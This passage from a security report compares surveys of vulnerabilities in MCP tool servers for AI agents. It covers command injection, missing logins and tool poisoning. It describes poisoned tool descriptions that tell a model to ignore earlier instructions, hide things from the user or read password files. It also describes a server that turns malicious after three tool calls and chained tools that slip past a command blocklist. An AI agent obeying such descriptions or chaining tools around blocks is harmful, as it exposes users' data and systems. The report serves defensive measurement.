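Even an accurate exposure finding doesn't prove that strangers can reach a server, because Kraishan examined code rather than running systems, and an operator may have put a firewall or login gateway in front of the server. Older code seems to be less secure. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, an outdated way of connecting over HTTP, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those that declared its replacement.

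The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed flaws, so Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. The true figures could exceed them by more than the paper suggests. Of the 120 files without a finding, two contained a real flaw, a miss rate of 1.7%. If those files were typical, the same rate across the other 244,000 or so files without a finding would mean about 4,000 files with a missed flaw, compared with only 4,719 findings reported by the scanner in total. Two files are too few for a firm estimate, but both contained token passthrough, which could therefore be much more common than 0.54%.

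### Why estimates of command injection differ so much

The security vendor Securin reports that attackers could inject system commands into 70% of the servers it scanned, or 1,770 repositories, and calls these flaws "live, exploitable vulnerabilities". Securin's figure is almost 400 times Kraishan's corrected one.

Kraishan's figure may be too low, but other evidence suggests the true rate is much closer to it than to Securin's. *ToFu* found three command injection flaws in 273 servers, so at most about 1% of the servers had a flaw it detected. Unreviewed reports can also be mostly wrong. When Trend Micro had AI agents search MCP repositories, reviewers confirmed only about 4% of the sampled reports.

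Estimates also depend on what counts as a flaw. SCAN-MCP, the scanner in *Agent Smith in Action*, produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. Analysts tested 150 of the reports in a sandbox and reproduced 124, a precision of 83%. But to confirm a report, they only had to reproduce the effect it described, such as starting a program or changing a file. Some servers are designed to do these things, so an accurate report can describe an intended feature. The number of reports also doesn't show how many servers have a flaw, because many reports can concern the same server.

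About 31% of SCAN-MCP's reports involved several tools used in sequence, a kind of weakness the census could not find. In one example, a server's command tool blocked dangerous commands, but another tool on the same server could write a dangerous command into a script that the command tool would then run. Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 sampled reports of this kind. When they tried only the last step of each confirmed sequence, the attack never worked.

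*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records and confirmed that 24 concerned MCP. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution accounted for most of them. Researchers look for such flaws and request CVE numbers for them, but one operator's failure to turn on a login rarely gets a number. CVE lists therefore tend to overstate the share of severe coding flaws relative to careless settings.

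### How many live servers require a login

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers, 380 of 414, lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth can still restrict access with a fixed token or an API key. Some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess and so gave no real protection, but others may have worked properly. Padilla later blurs the difference between lacking OAuth and lacking any authentication by referring to the "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers".

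Padilla's choice of servers also pushed the figure up. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, and writes in the ethics section that all tested servers were reachable with "no authentication requirement". A server with a properly enforced OAuth login would therefore usually have been excluded. The 91.8% applies only to servers that Padilla could reach without authentication, not to MCP servers in general.

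A more useful count comes from the run of 21 July, in which 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. This may still be too high an estimate for all live servers, because the 464 include only servers that accepted the opening message.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) offers a better comparison because it covers 7,973 live servers, including ones that require a login. It found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 23%, since a server can show its list of tools to anyone and still require a key to use them.

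Leaving a server open can be reasonable. A server that returns public weather data, for example, has little to protect. The authentication study examined a random selection of open servers and found one that exposed real sensitive information.

Both live figures are far above the census's 6.83% for exposure, but the census covered a different population. Many servers in the registry are packages that people run on their own machines, where the operating system controls who can use them.

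Padilla's most alarming number is 687 tools that could run system commands without a login. It is hard to interpret because one server can offer many such tools, and Padilla identified them partly by their names and descriptions. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report from the internet-scanning company Censys, gives the same number as its count of "System Control" services among the 12,520 MCP services Censys found in April 2026. The match may be a coincidence or a mix-up. Padilla's count of servers rated critical is easier to interpret. In the July run, 41 of the 464 servers had this rating, which the paper equates with command execution without a login.

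Three days after that run, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) no longer responded. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without security review, but it could equally mean that many were short-lived experiments. Only nine of the 41 critical servers had stopped responding, so the most dangerous ones tended to stay online longer.

Some of the 68 reported flaws also rest on indirect evidence, because Padilla avoided reading private data. In one case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch a cloud metadata address, compared with 0.3 seconds for other requests. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the metadata service. The delay suggests that the server tried, but a metadata service usually answers almost immediately, so the connection may have failed. The maintainer fixed the flaw by restricting the tool to approved websites.

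### Why the counts of poisoned tools disagree

Kraishan found no poisoned tool descriptions, Padilla flagged 47 of 414 servers (11.4%) for tool poisoning, and Hasan and colleagues reported a rate of 5.5%, but these results conflict less than they seem to.

Kraishan's scanner searched tool descriptions for obviously suspicious text, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read a password file. It ignored defensive wording, such as a warning not to treat some text as an instruction. It also skipped test and demonstration folders, whereas most of the suspicious descriptions Li and Gao found were demonstrations.

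Kraishan found no cases of such obvious poisoning in 14,353 servers and calculates that the true rate is probably below 0.03%. But the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, and the same calculation with 4,238 gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. That is still very low, though it applies only to wording the scanner could recognise.

Padilla's tool poisoning category is much broader. It includes a check for tool lists that change without notice and another for servers that repeat a fake tool definition that the tester sends them. A server can fail either check even if nobody has written a malicious description. Under Padilla's scoring system, suspicious wording alone scores too low to appear in the results, so most of the 47 flags probably came from other evidence. Padilla has not measured the precision of these checks and advises readers to treat the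 counts as estimates.

The 5.5% figure is based on four servers. Hasan and colleagues used mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs that reads the descriptions a running server supplies. Each server took a lot of work to set up, so they chose a random sample of 83 from their 583 popular repositories. The scanner worked on 60 at first and on 73 after its developers fixed a bug. It flagged four for what the researchers call "potential" tool poisoning. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. A scanner can also flag an honest description, such as the one for the email tool that told the model to call a second tool afterwards.

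| Survey | What counted as tool poisoning | Where the researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Openly malicious wording | Source code from the official registry | 0 of 14,353 servers |
| Padilla | Suspicious wording, changing tool lists and repeated fake definitions | Live servers that accepted requests | 47 of 414 servers |
| Hasan and colleagues | Anything mcp-scan flagged | Popular GitHub projects that they could run | 4 of 73 servers |

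Openly malicious descriptions therefore seem to be rare in published code. The surveys provide much weaker evidence about hidden ones. The productivity-suite server, for instance, showed harmless descriptions until an agent had called its tools three times. None of these counts measures how an agent would respond to a poisoned description, which tests such as those by Yang and colleagues examine.

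Chen, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking MCP Security* that much of what people know about MCP security comes from applying scanners of unclear reliability to a small number of cases.

### Popularity as a sign of safety

Picking the currency converter with the most GitHub stars would help the shop's developer only a little. Across all 14,353 servers, Kraishan found a correlation of 0.008, or practically zero, between a server's rank by stars and its rank by number of findings.

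Kraishan also divided the servers into ten groups by popularity. High-severity findings were rarest in the most popular group, at 7.5%, and most common in the second least popular, at 18.6%. The groups in between followed no clear order. Half of the servers had no stars or only one, so a developer can't use stars to tell many of them apart.

Stars matter more among servers of the same size and age. Kraishan estimates that the odds of a high-severity finding are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds. In the same model, having about 13 times as many files would cancel the advantage of 1,000 stars. Part of the effect of code size is an artefact of scanning, because more code gives the scanner more chances to match a pattern.

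Recent maintenance and having a licence didn't predict findings once Kraishan accounted for size and age. Archived projects, which their owners have stopped maintaining, had about one and a half times the odds of a finding compared with other projects. Together, the visible details explained very little of the variation between servers. The statistical model also used the scanner's uncorrected findings, so it partly predicts false alarms.

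The publisher's identity may be a better guide. SonarQube found no flaws in the 61 servers that Hasan and colleagues classed as official, meaning that the company behind the service maintained them. At the average rate of 7.2%, about four of them would have had a flaw, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But a clean scan is only limited evidence that a server is safe. Anthropic's reference Git server also came from an official source, and its worst problem appeared only when it was used with another server.

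### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys would include the shop's own orders server. Companies build many servers for internal use and don't list them in registries, publish their code or put them on the public internet. Private servers could be safer on average, because a security team may have reviewed them, or less safe, because developers expect only colleagues to use them.

Live surveys also can't reach local servers. Kraishan could read the published code of many local servers but not users' configuration entries, credentials and permissions for them. Kraishan could not examine any code for a third of the registry's servers. Padilla covered only a small part of even the public internet. Censys counted 12,520 MCP services in late April 2026, while Padilla cites a 1 May search of Censys data that returned about 21,000. OX Security estimated that there were up to 200,000 vulnerable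 instances but did not publish how it reached that figure.

The surveys focus on tool servers, so they don't show how many companies run LangGraph without strict mode, let strangers edit a launch command, or keep logs too poor for an investigation. Those weaknesses depend on how each company sets up its agent, which scanning a registry won't reveal.

The percentages also give every server equal weight. One flaw in a widely used email server could affect more people than flaws in a thousand abandoned experimental servers. To estimate how many users are at risk, researchers would need to know how many people run each server and what data it can access.

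Finally, none of the surveys measures harm. A pattern in code shows that a flaw may exist, and a successful test shows that someone could have exploited it, but neither shows that an attacker did. The evidence of real attacks on Langflow, LiteLLM and users of postmark-mcp came from monitoring and incident reports, which are also incomplete because an operator with poor logs may never notice that an attacker has copied a customer's order.
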